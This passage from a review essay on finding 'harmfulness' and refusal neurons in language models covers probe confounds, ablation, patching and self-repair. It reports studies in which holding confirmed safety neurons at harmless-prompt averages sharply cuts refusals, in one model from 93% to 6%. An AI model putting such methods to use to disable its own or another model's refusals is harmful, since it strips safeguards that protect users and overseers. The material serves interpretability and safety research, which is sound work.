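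because $\Pi^{\top}\Pi$ is the identity matrix. The layer's output is exactly the same, but every neuron may have a new number. Separate training runs start from different random weights and have no reason to settle on the same order. The layers may not even have the same size: Llama-3.2-1B has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer, and Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944.

A researcher could instead run the same prompts through two models and pair up neurons whose activations rise and fall together. This would show whether a neuron selected in one model has a counterpart in the other, and whether a probe selects that counterpart too. No study of harmfulness neurons appears to have tried this. Even if two unrelated models each have a few dozen safety neurons in their middle layers, those neurons may respond to different things.

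## Do the selected neurons respond to harm or to something that accompanies it?

A neuron can appear in every refit and still have little to do with harm. If harmful and benign prompts differ in some other way, a neuron that tracks that difference also predicts the label, and refitting on similar prompts will keep selecting it.

### A phrasing neuron that every fit selects

Suppose a dataset has 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. Most of the harmful prompts are "how to" questions, and most of the benign ones are reasoning problems. Neuron Q is active on every "how to" question and on nothing else. Neuron H is active on 80% of the harmful prompts, whatever their form, and on none of the benign ones.

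| Prompts | Number in the dataset | Neuron Q active | Neuron H active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful "how to" questions | 190 | 100% | 80% |
| Harmful requests in another form | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| Benign "how to" questions | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Benign reasoning problems | 190 | 0% | 0% |

Neuron Q looks like the better harm detector. Its correlation with the label is 0.90 and its AUROC is 0.95, against 0.82 and 0.90 for neuron H. In the lasso from the two-neuron example, any $\lambda$ between 0.59 and 0.90 keeps only Q, and a weaker penalty adds H without dropping Q. The selection is also stable, because Q would have the higher correlation in more than 99 of 100 fresh samples of this size from the same sources.

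On a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt, Q's AUROC would fall to 0.5, while H's would stay at 0.90. Refitting with a new seed, a bootstrap resample or a second list of harmful "how to" questions can't reveal this, because the imbalance remains. Behrouzi and colleagues also contrast dangerous questions with reasoning problems, so their high overlaps could have come from neurons like Q.

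### Rival explanations and the controls for them

Phrasing is only one of the things that can accompany harm. Each rival explanation calls for a different control.

| What the neuron may respond to | Control | What a harm neuron should do |
|---|---|---|
| Question format | Matched pairs: the same sentence with a harmless object | Respond only to the harmful version |
| Dangerous vocabulary | Harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process" | Stay inactive |
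| Topic | Harmless questions on the same subject, such as how banks spot forged cheques | Stay inactive |
| The coming refusal | Harmful prompts that the model answers, and harmless ones that it refuses | Follow the harm, whatever the reply |
| Nothing (a chance match) | The same prompts with shuffled labels | Lose its correlation with the label |

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), for example, builds matched pairs from harmful prompts in a benchmark called BailBench and benign versions written by a language model, about 500 of each. A pair stays in only if at least two of three AI judges call the original unambiguously harmful and the rewrite unambiguously benign. In a blind check of 15 pairs, human labels agreed on 29 of the 30 prompts.

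But matching can introduce a new difference. If a language model writes only the benign half of each pair, a neuron that tracks machine-written text could separate the two halves. This is a realistic risk, because the study of AI-text detection in BERT found that such text is easy to detect from a model's activations. Having the same model rewrite both halves would reduce the risk.

### Do probes for malicious prompts learn surface patterns?

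In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran several of these controls on probes for malicious prompts. Their probes are linear classifiers that take the last layer's whole residual stream at the last token as input, so the results concern what a probe learns from such data and do not test individual neurons.

Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions, and tested them on other datasets. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the benign prompts in a new set, but only 0% to 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in another benchmark, AdvBench.

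Each test set contains only one class, so a probe that calls nearly everything benign will produce these figures, which look worse than guessing. Accuracy alone cannot rule out that such a probe still ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, as the hallucination probe trained on NQ-Open did on BioASQ despite a badly placed threshold. Another possibility is that the probes learned to tell questions from commands. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist mostly of commands, whereas one of the harmful training sets is called ForbiddenQuestions.

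The next experiment gives better evidence about phrasing. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as benign and called the rest malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

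The instructions asked for substitutes that sound or look like the original words, so the rewrites were sometimes odd, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some false alarms could therefore be reactions to strange text. A simpler possible explanation for the recovery after rephrasing is that the probes classify anything in GPT-4o's usual style as benign. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would test this, because a probe that tracks harm should still flag them.

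Vocabulary also seems to affect the probes, which flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions with alarming words. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, and in most cases more than 95%. The labels in these datasets can therefore be predicted without understanding harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues.

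Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. The models can therefore judge harm on these datasets. But cruder cues already separated the classes in the probes' training data, so training did little to make the probes rely on that judgement.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, found a smaller drop with probes on the outputs of attention layers. Mean accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out data from the original sources to 0.65 on a combination of HarmBench and school mathematics problems.

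An L1 probe fitted to feed-forward neurons on the same prompts could use the same shortcuts. The penalty may even make it rely on them more, because using one neuron that responds to phrasing and separates nearly all the prompts incurs a smaller penalty than using several neurons that each respond to one kind of harm.

### How alarming words affect the model itself

Selecting a neuron that responds to dangerous words is not necessarily a mistake, because the model's own refusals depend on such words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added a single unrelated dangerous word to prompts that models had previously answered. Adding the word at the end raised the refusal rate in all eight models tested, by 10 to 49 percentage points.

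To see what happens inside the models, they attached 24 pairs of words to each of 96 prompts. Each pair has a harm word and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, they subtracted the hidden state with the neutral word from the hidden state with the harm word, just before the model starts its reply, and split the difference into four parts:

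$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the shift common to all prompts and harm words, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ on the word, and $I_{pw}$ on the combination. In Qwen3.5-4B, the common shift makes up 30% of the total squared size and the word-specific part 15%. Most harm words therefore shift the model in a similar direction. The feed-forward parts of the late layers produce 73% of the shift, so an L1 probe could plausibly select late feed-forward neurons.

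At the harm word's position, by contrast, 70% to 88% of the difference is specific to the word, and this part hardly predicts refusal. A probe that takes the maximum over all tokens can therefore select neurons that respond to particular words, while a probe applied at the end of the prompt tends to select neurons that respond to the common shift.

It is less clear that the models react to the word alone. In a follow-up with 20 benign prompts, the ten words that shifted Qwen3.5-4B most raised refusals by 37 points compared with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. If the model treats an added slur as something to write about, the request is in a sense more harmful. XSTest avoids this ambiguity because its alarming words have a clear, harmless meaning in context.

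### What shuffled labels can and cannot test

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the representation and how much from the probe's own ability to learn. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model older than BERT. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising words and memorising their random labels.

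Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents than the linear probe's. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises this kind as a fairly trivial task that looks nothing like natural language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same label.

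For a harmfulness probe, the simplest version of this control is to shuffle the labels across all prompts and refit. Any neurons the probe still selects are chance matches, so this is a useful check for a penalty that is too weak. But it can't distinguish neurons that respond to harm from neurons that respond to phrasing, because shuffling breaks the label's link to both. Neurons Q and H would both have correlations near zero with the shuffled labels, so both would pass.

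A better control lets the probe still use the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the chain, so one control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect something besides position.

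The same idea shows that neuron Q responds to phrasing. Suppose a researcher shuffles the harm labels among the 200 "how to" questions, and separately among the 200 other prompts. The first group still has 190 harmful labels and the second still has 10, so Q's correlation with the shuffled labels remains exactly 0.90. Neuron H's correlation falls from 0.82 to about 0.66. A neuron whose correlation doesn't fall after this kind of shuffle is tracking the phrasing. However, the researcher must already suspect phrasing to run this test, and each other suspected shortcut needs its own grouping.

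### Harmfulness or the coming refusal?

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a neuron that prepares a refusal also predicts harm. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) filtered its validation and test sets to keep only harmful instructions that the model leaned towards refusing and harmless ones that it leaned towards answering. Filtering like this suits a study of refusal, but the resulting prompts can't be used to tell a harm neuron from a refusal neuron.

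Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They read the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction and again a few tokens later, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn. At the first position, their hidden states clustered by harmfulness, so accepted harmful instructions were closer to refused harmful ones than to accepted harmless ones. At the second, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

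The team's longer account acknowledges another explanation for the second result. The model may have misclassified the exceptions, in which case the later position could still represent its classification of prompts as harmful or harmless. To test between the two explanations, the team computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one, then added each to the model's hidden states. Both made the model refuse harmless instructions. The team then asked the model whether a prompt could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

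For a harmless prompt such as a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The unchanged "No" is weak evidence by itself, because a refusal might also begin with "No". The team's conference slides include a more telling example, in which the model normally answers "Certainly" about a request to make a bomb, but answers "No" when the refusal direction is added. If the refusal direction had made the request seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". The direction seems to push the model towards the wording of a refusal, whatever the question.

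The slides also report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The low similarity may be partly due to the different token positions, so the experiments with the changed question are better evidence that the directions do different things.

Reading at the end of the instruction has its own confound, because the last token varies from prompt to prompt. For example, questions end in a question mark and commands usually don't. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, which token came last explained where prompts fell along a harm direction read at that position. The position after the fixed markers avoids this confound because its token is the same for every prompt, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues found refusal encoded there. Comparing harmful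 and harmless instructions that end in the same token would remove the confound without moving to the later position.

Refusal can't explain everything that probes detect. Wang and colleagues repeated their tests on base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Probes on the base versions of Gemma-3-4b, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were at least 99.2% accurate on familiar data, about the same as on the chat versions, so they must be detecting something other than a planned refusal. It may be phrasing, because accuracy dropped on unfamiliar data as much as it did with the chat versions.

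All this evidence concerns directions in the residual stream, but it suggests that which token a neuron study reads will influence whether it finds harm neurons or refusal neurons. For instance, if the last prompt token in *Tripwire* comes after the fixed markers, many of the neurons it selects may track the coming refusal. Comparing their activations on harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses would help to settle this. The distinction matters in practice because *HARC* (2026), a training method for safer models, relies on linking the harm and refusal directions more closely.

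### Is harmfulness one concept?

The label "harmful" covers fraud, weapons, racial abuse and much else. If a model represents these separately, it may have no single neuron for harmfulness in general that a probe could find.

Shah and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm and compared the weight vectors. In all but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length. If the vectors have equal length, pairs of them must have an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Shah and colleagues conclude that the 55 directions lie close to a single line, which would suggest that the model has something like a general harmfulness signal.

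The design of the experiment could produce the same result without such a signal. If all 55 probes compare questions from CatHarmfulQA with the same ten Alpaca prompts, the direction for category $k$ is roughly $s + u_k$. Here $s$ is the difference between CatHarmfulQA questions in general and the Alpaca prompts, and $u_k$ is what sets category $k$ apart from the other categories. If the $u_k$ are unrelated to $s$ and to each other, the cosine similarity between two directions is

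$$\frac{\lVert s \rVert^2}{\lVert s \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert u \rVert$ is the typical length of a $u_k$. It reaches 0.95 when $s$ is about 4.4 times as long as $u$. The shared part $s$ includes harm, but also every other difference between the two collections, such as question format, length and style. Sampling noise adds to it as well. With only ten shared safe prompts and ten harmful ones per category, simple differences between averages would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even if the collections did not differ at all.

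Some of their other results fit this explanation. When they scored words from unrelated text, the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". They also grouped the 55 directions by similarity, and the groups matched the broader categories of harm about as well as chance would (average agreement was 0.0003, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). Either the category-specific parts carry little information or ten prompts are too few to estimate them.

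The small samples also make the accuracy figures less reliable. An 80–10–10 split of 20 prompts leaves two for testing. The probes train on individual tokens, which gives many more data points, but tokens from the same prompt are not independent. If the split was by token, the test set contains tokens from prompts that are also in the training set.

Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained new probes. Their accuracy averaged about 0.87, compared with 0.90 before. The information that separates the prompts is therefore redundant, but the result does not show whether that information is about harm.

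Zhao, Huang and colleagues conclude instead that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. If so, the common direction that Shah and colleagues found may partly represent refusal. Giving each kind of harm its own matched benign prompts would remove the shared baseline and make the two studies easier to compare.

A sparse L1 probe for harmfulness in general will tend to miss neurons that respond to only one category of harm, however accurate they are, and favour neurons that respond to something most of the harmful prompts share. Suppose that fraud makes up 10% of the harmful prompts, and that a perfect fraud neuron is active on all of them and on nothing else. In a balanced dataset, its correlation with the harmfulness label is only 0.23. With 400 prompts, the best of a million unrelated neurons would have a slightly higher correlation by chance.

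People also do not fully agree on which prompts are harmful. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and they disagreed more about prompts in the middle-to-high range than about the rest. Yes-or-no labels hide this disagreement. Probes trained on two datasets with different thresholds for "harmful" could select different neurons, even if both datasets contain the same topics and phrasing.

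### Polysemantic neurons and the choice of dataset

A neuron can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that each neuron responds to only one, either harm or something that accompanies it. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons.

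*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent one concept along the direction (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Each neuron would respond to both concepts, but there would be no superposition, because the two directions are orthogonal and the concepts don't interfere. To represent three concepts, the layer could place their directions 120° apart, but each concept would then also register along the other two directions at −0.5 times its strength. In thousands of dimensions, a network can fit far more directions than neurons with much less interference.

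A polysemantic neuron's apparent meaning depends on the dataset. For example, a neuron that responds to both poisons and cooking ingredients would look like a poison neuron if the dataset compared questions about poisoning with reasoning problems. If the dataset compared those questions with recipes, the same neuron would be active on both classes and wouldn't help a probe tell them apart. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this problem among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons, citing a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues for the finding that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

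### Are neurons cleaner than researchers thought?

Several studies from 2026 challenge that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) examined Qwen3-32B and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata describes the essay as an informal working hypothesis. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to ignore. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

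Weak activations matter because a linear probe multiplies all of a neuron's activations by the same weight. If a neuron for bombs also responds weakly to fireworks, that response will raise the probe's harm score.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied how neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B affect the rest of the network and found that most have a single or clearly dominant function, though some are polysemantic. An AI judge that had read a short description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but the comparison passages were random text. Telling a passage about bombs from random text is much easier than telling a request to build a bomb from a history of the Manhattan Project, and showing that a neuron responds to harm requires the harder test.

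They also found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's switchable feed-forward blocks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a fairly small set of neurons can account for a model's computations. Replying to the two essays on clean neurons, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. A larger model may give an L1 probe more neurons to choose from, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

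Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output instead of only what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But the same neuron can still play a part in very different contexts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel.

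That neuron has a simple, consistent function, but a probe could easily select it by mistake as encoding harm. In a dataset with many questions about cracking passwords and none about the Bible, its activity would predict the label "harmful". A description of its output would reveal the mistake. Neuron Q is even simpler. It responds only to "how to" questions, so it is perfectly clean, but it doesn't encode harm either. Cleaner neurons make it easier to find out what a probe has selected, but they don't ensure that the probe selects neurons that encode harm.

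*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on harm. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions and the neuron's effect on the output. Because they did not fit the selection to harmful and benign prompts, a mismatch between two such datasets could not have determined which neurons they chose. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Their advantage over keyword search suggests that they respond to more than a list of dangerous words. Their lower accuracy than trained classifiers is harder to interpret, since a classifier can gain accuracy from the same shortcuts that would lead a probe to select neuron Q.

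## Do ablation and patching confirm the selected neurons?

A probe only reads activations, so even a perfectly stable selection wouldn't show that the model uses the selected neurons. To test this, researchers change the neurons' activations and measure the effect on the output. For safety neurons, they usually measure the refusal rate, so these tests cover harm recognition only to the extent that it leads to refusals.

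### Necessity, sufficiency and the size of the change

A necessity test changes the selected neurons while the model processes a harmful prompt, and the neurons pass if the model refuses less often. A sufficiency test copies their activations from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one, and they pass if the model starts to refuse. Sufficiency tests can also ablate everything except the selected neurons and check whether performance holds up, as *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* did with its second probe.

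The result can depend heavily on which value replaces the original activation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the common choices on a single scale. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on one prompt, $a'$ its activation on a matched prompt of the opposite class, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing $a$ with a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a} .$$

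A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its activations on the harmful prompt and the matched harmless one, and −1 gives it its activation from the opposite prompt. For example, if a neuron's activation is 2.6 on the harmful prompt and 2.4 on the harmless one, a dose of −1 swaps the two values.

| Intervention on the harmful prompt | New activation | Dose |
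|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1 |
| Mean ablation, averaging over both kinds of prompt | 2.5 | 0 |
| Patching from the harmless prompt | 2.4 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −25 |

Zero ablation changes this neuron's activation 13 times as much as patching does, and most of that change is unrelated to harm. If refusals fall after zero ablation, the cause may simply be the loss of the roughly constant input of 2.5 that the neuron supplies on every prompt.

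Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons like this in Qwen3-0.6B. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about a capital city. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 selected neurons lowered the preference by 24% on ten new questions. But replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their typical activation was 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12 from question to question, so they could hardly have carried information about any particular capital.

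A harmfulness study could run a similar check by replacing the selected neurons' activations on a harmful prompt with those from either another harmful prompt or a matched harmless one. If the neurons track harm in general, activations from another harmful prompt should leave refusals largely unchanged, while those from a harmless prompt should reduce refusals. Patching neurons that matter only because of their constant activation level would have little effect with either source.

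### Random neurons and near-duplicates as controls

Most studies compare the selected neurons with random ones from the same layers to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The comparison is worth running because, when Cavus and colleagues tested H-Neurons on TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy more than half as much as suppressing the H-Neurons did.

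A random neuron is a weak control. Hardly any of a model's hundreds of thousands of neurons are related to the behaviour, so a larger effect than a random neuron's is little evidence that L1 chose the right neuron from a correlated cluster. To test that choice, the control should be an unselected neuron from the same cluster. Cavus and colleagues propose drawing controls from neurons that correlate strongly with a selected one, but leave this for future work.

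The stronger control could also distinguish between neurons that a probe cannot tell apart. Two neurons may be active on exactly the same prompts and still add different directions to the residual stream, because each has its own column in $W_{\text{down}}$. An L1 probe is fitted only to activations, so it doesn't use these columns. If ablating the selected neuron reduces refusals and ablating its near-duplicate does not, the two neurons differ causally despite their similar activations. If both ablations have the same effect, the probe's choice between the neurons was arbitrary. A third run that ablates both would show whether each neuron had been compensating for the loss of the other.

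### Two disjoint sets that both pass

Suppose that neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, apart from a little noise. An L1 probe keeps one of them, and the sample determines which. The model refuses with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(8s - 4)}},$$

where $s$ depends on how later layers combine the two neurons. The table gives the refusal rates for three possibilities.

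| How later layers combine A and B | Harmful prompt, nothing changed | One neuron at zero | Both at zero | Harmless prompt, one neuron patched to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average: $s = (A+B)/2$ | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Either is enough: $s = \max(A, B)$ | 98% | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Both are needed: $s = \min(A, B)$ | 98% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If the model averages neurons A and B, ablating A would cut refusals by 48 percentage points, ablating random neurons would have no effect, and patching A into harmless prompts would produce refusals. The same tests on B would give the same results. A team whose probe selected either neuron would be right that it matters, but wrong to call it the one neuron that encodes harm.

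Suppose a model relies entirely on two neurons, A and B, to recognize harmful prompts. If either neuron is enough, ablating A alone has no effect. If the model needs both, patching A's activation from a harmful prompt into a harmless one has no effect. The same is true if A and B are two groups of neurons with no members in common.

Yavuz looked for such groups in real models by testing every subset of 12 selected neurons. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To reach the answer, Scar, a model has to identify the main character, Simba. When Yavuz patched the 12 neurons with their activations from a question about who that character is, the models switched to preferring "Simba". Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, patching all 12 neurons caused this kind of switch in 28 of 32 cases, and patching random neurons never did.

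In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the switch alone, and sometimes a single neuron was enough. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results. If refusals behave similarly, many small groups of neurons will look sufficient on borderline prompts.

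Larger circuits can also have alternatives. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two circuits in one model that overlap by only 4.1%. Both perfectly perform the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary.

### Self-repair

The same naming task provides a well-studied example of redundancy. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, three attention heads (parallel units in a layer's attention part) copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model normally favours the right name by a margin of 2.57, and that ablating the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum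 of their separate effects.

When a component is ablated, later components can compensate for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer is ablated during factual recall, another increases its contribution. It also raises the problem of whether to attribute the output to the layer the intact model relies on or the one that takes over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied ordinary training text and found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy. Part of the repair came from a small set of neurons that erase what earlier components have written.

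Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, gradient and lack of effect when ablated. They therefore measure each component's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and rank components by how much the effect grows. This ranking recovered the eight known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best intact-model score they tested. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the method was not simply finding heads that become important after any damage.

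Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which nothing switches on after the ablation. Suppose a main neuron adds 5 to a model's score for an answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the main neuron adds, so the net contribution is 3. Removing the main neuron lowers the score by 3 instead of 5, because the later neuron stops subtracting 2. A researcher who sees only the ablation could conclude that some component had compensated for 2 of the 5 lost.

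They tested this on judgements of whether statements are true, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. As they gradually weakened the signal from the main neurons, the contributions of 68 of 81 later components changed roughly linearly, as a fixed opposing or supporting connection predicts. Of these 68, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 supported it. All 81 components had outputs that favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In the GPT-2 naming task, the contributions of seven of the ten heads they could test also changed linearly, and all seven heads opposed the main signal.

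On either explanation, ablating one safety neuron can understate how much the intact model relies on it. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a researcher can examine the intact model to find many of the neurons that compensate for its loss, and can get some idea of their strength from the weights alone. If the backups are fully dormant instead, they would show up only after the main neurons had been removed.

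### Testing safety neurons in ten vision-language models

Li, Zhang and colleagues took self-repair into account when they searched for safety neurons in ten models that accept both text and images. They counted the outputs of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ as separate neurons and included coordinates of the attention output. They wanted to find neurons that drive refusals, so their text probes compared harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. This comparison cannot separate neurons that encode harmfulness from neurons that drive refusals.

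A thresholded probe selected 1,800 to 2,300 candidate neurons per model. For the causal test, the researchers replaced a candidate's activation on 250 harmful prompts with its average on harmless ones. They avoided zero ablation because it can push the model into states that no real prompt produces. They measured how much the replacement reduced the model's probability of beginning its response with the first word of a stock refusal phrase.

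To judge whether the change was large, they made the same replacement in 300 control neurons outside the candidate pool. They kept a candidate if its effect stood out from the controls after a correction meant to limit false positives to 5% of the confirmed neurons. Over three rounds, 48 to 130 neurons per model passed, with an average of 88.

The researchers planned to run the causal test on up to 500 candidates, choosing those with the strongest probe scores. The first round confirmed 34 to 76 neurons, so the survival rate was about 7% to 15% if they tested all 500. The confirmed neurons make up about 4% of all candidates, but that figure understates the survival rate because more than a thousand weaker candidates per model went untested in that round. Even among the best-scoring candidates, most showed no clear effect on refusals, which is a reason for caution about thresholded probes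 in general, although self-repair may have hidden some effects.

Neurons did not need an especially large effect to pass. With 500 tests and 34 to 76 confirmed neurons, the correction requires an effect roughly 2.4 to 2.7 standard deviations above the control average. The calculation assumes the control neurons' effects are normally distributed. If a few ordinary neurons have unusually large effects, more than 5% of the confirmed neurons could be false positives. The controls also came from outside the pool of neurons the probe flagged, so the comparison does not test whether a confirmed neuron matters more than its near-duplicates.

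After each of the first two rounds, the team held the confirmed neurons at their average activations on harmless prompts and repeated the whole search. The table shows how many neurons each round found, and how far refusals fell when the team held all of a model's confirmed neurons at those averages at once. The new prompts come from the Do-Not-Answer dataset. An AI judge decided whether each response was a refusal, except in the last column, which counts only responses with stock phrases such as "I cannot".

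| Model | Neurons confirmed in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Fall in refusals, familiar sources (points) | Fall in refusals, new prompts (points) | Fall in stock phrases, new prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76, 22, 7 | 21.0 | 16.5 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34, 10, 4 | 33.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55, 26, 11 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50, 10, 13 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 28.0 |
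| Qwen3.5-9B | 67, 30, 3 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50, 55, 25 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 35.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60, 11, 11 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 43, 21, 13 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64, 29, 30 | 17.5 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40, 1, 10 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 17.0 |
| Average | 54, 22, 13 | 18.9 | 10.1 | 24.6 |

The second and third rounds supplied 39% of the confirmed neurons. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe these as backups that the dominant neurons had masked. Some probably are, but other things changed between rounds besides the silencing of earlier neurons. Removing those neurons from the search made room in the budget for candidates that the first round had not tested, and the team also refitted the probes and used a new set of control results. Measuring each later neuron's effect with the earlier ones active and then silenced, as Gong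 and colleagues do, would show which are backups.

On the new prompts, refusals fell by about half as much on average as on familiar ones. They fell much more, by an average of 43 points, in a different test using 472 harmful requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. Refusals fell from 93% to 6% in Qwen3-VL-2B, but only from 98% to 90% in Qwen3.5-9B. The confirmed neurons account for nearly all refusals of these requests in the first model and few in the second, at least once any backups have taken over. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models with results, so the effect was not due to broad damage.

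### Wording, decisions and images

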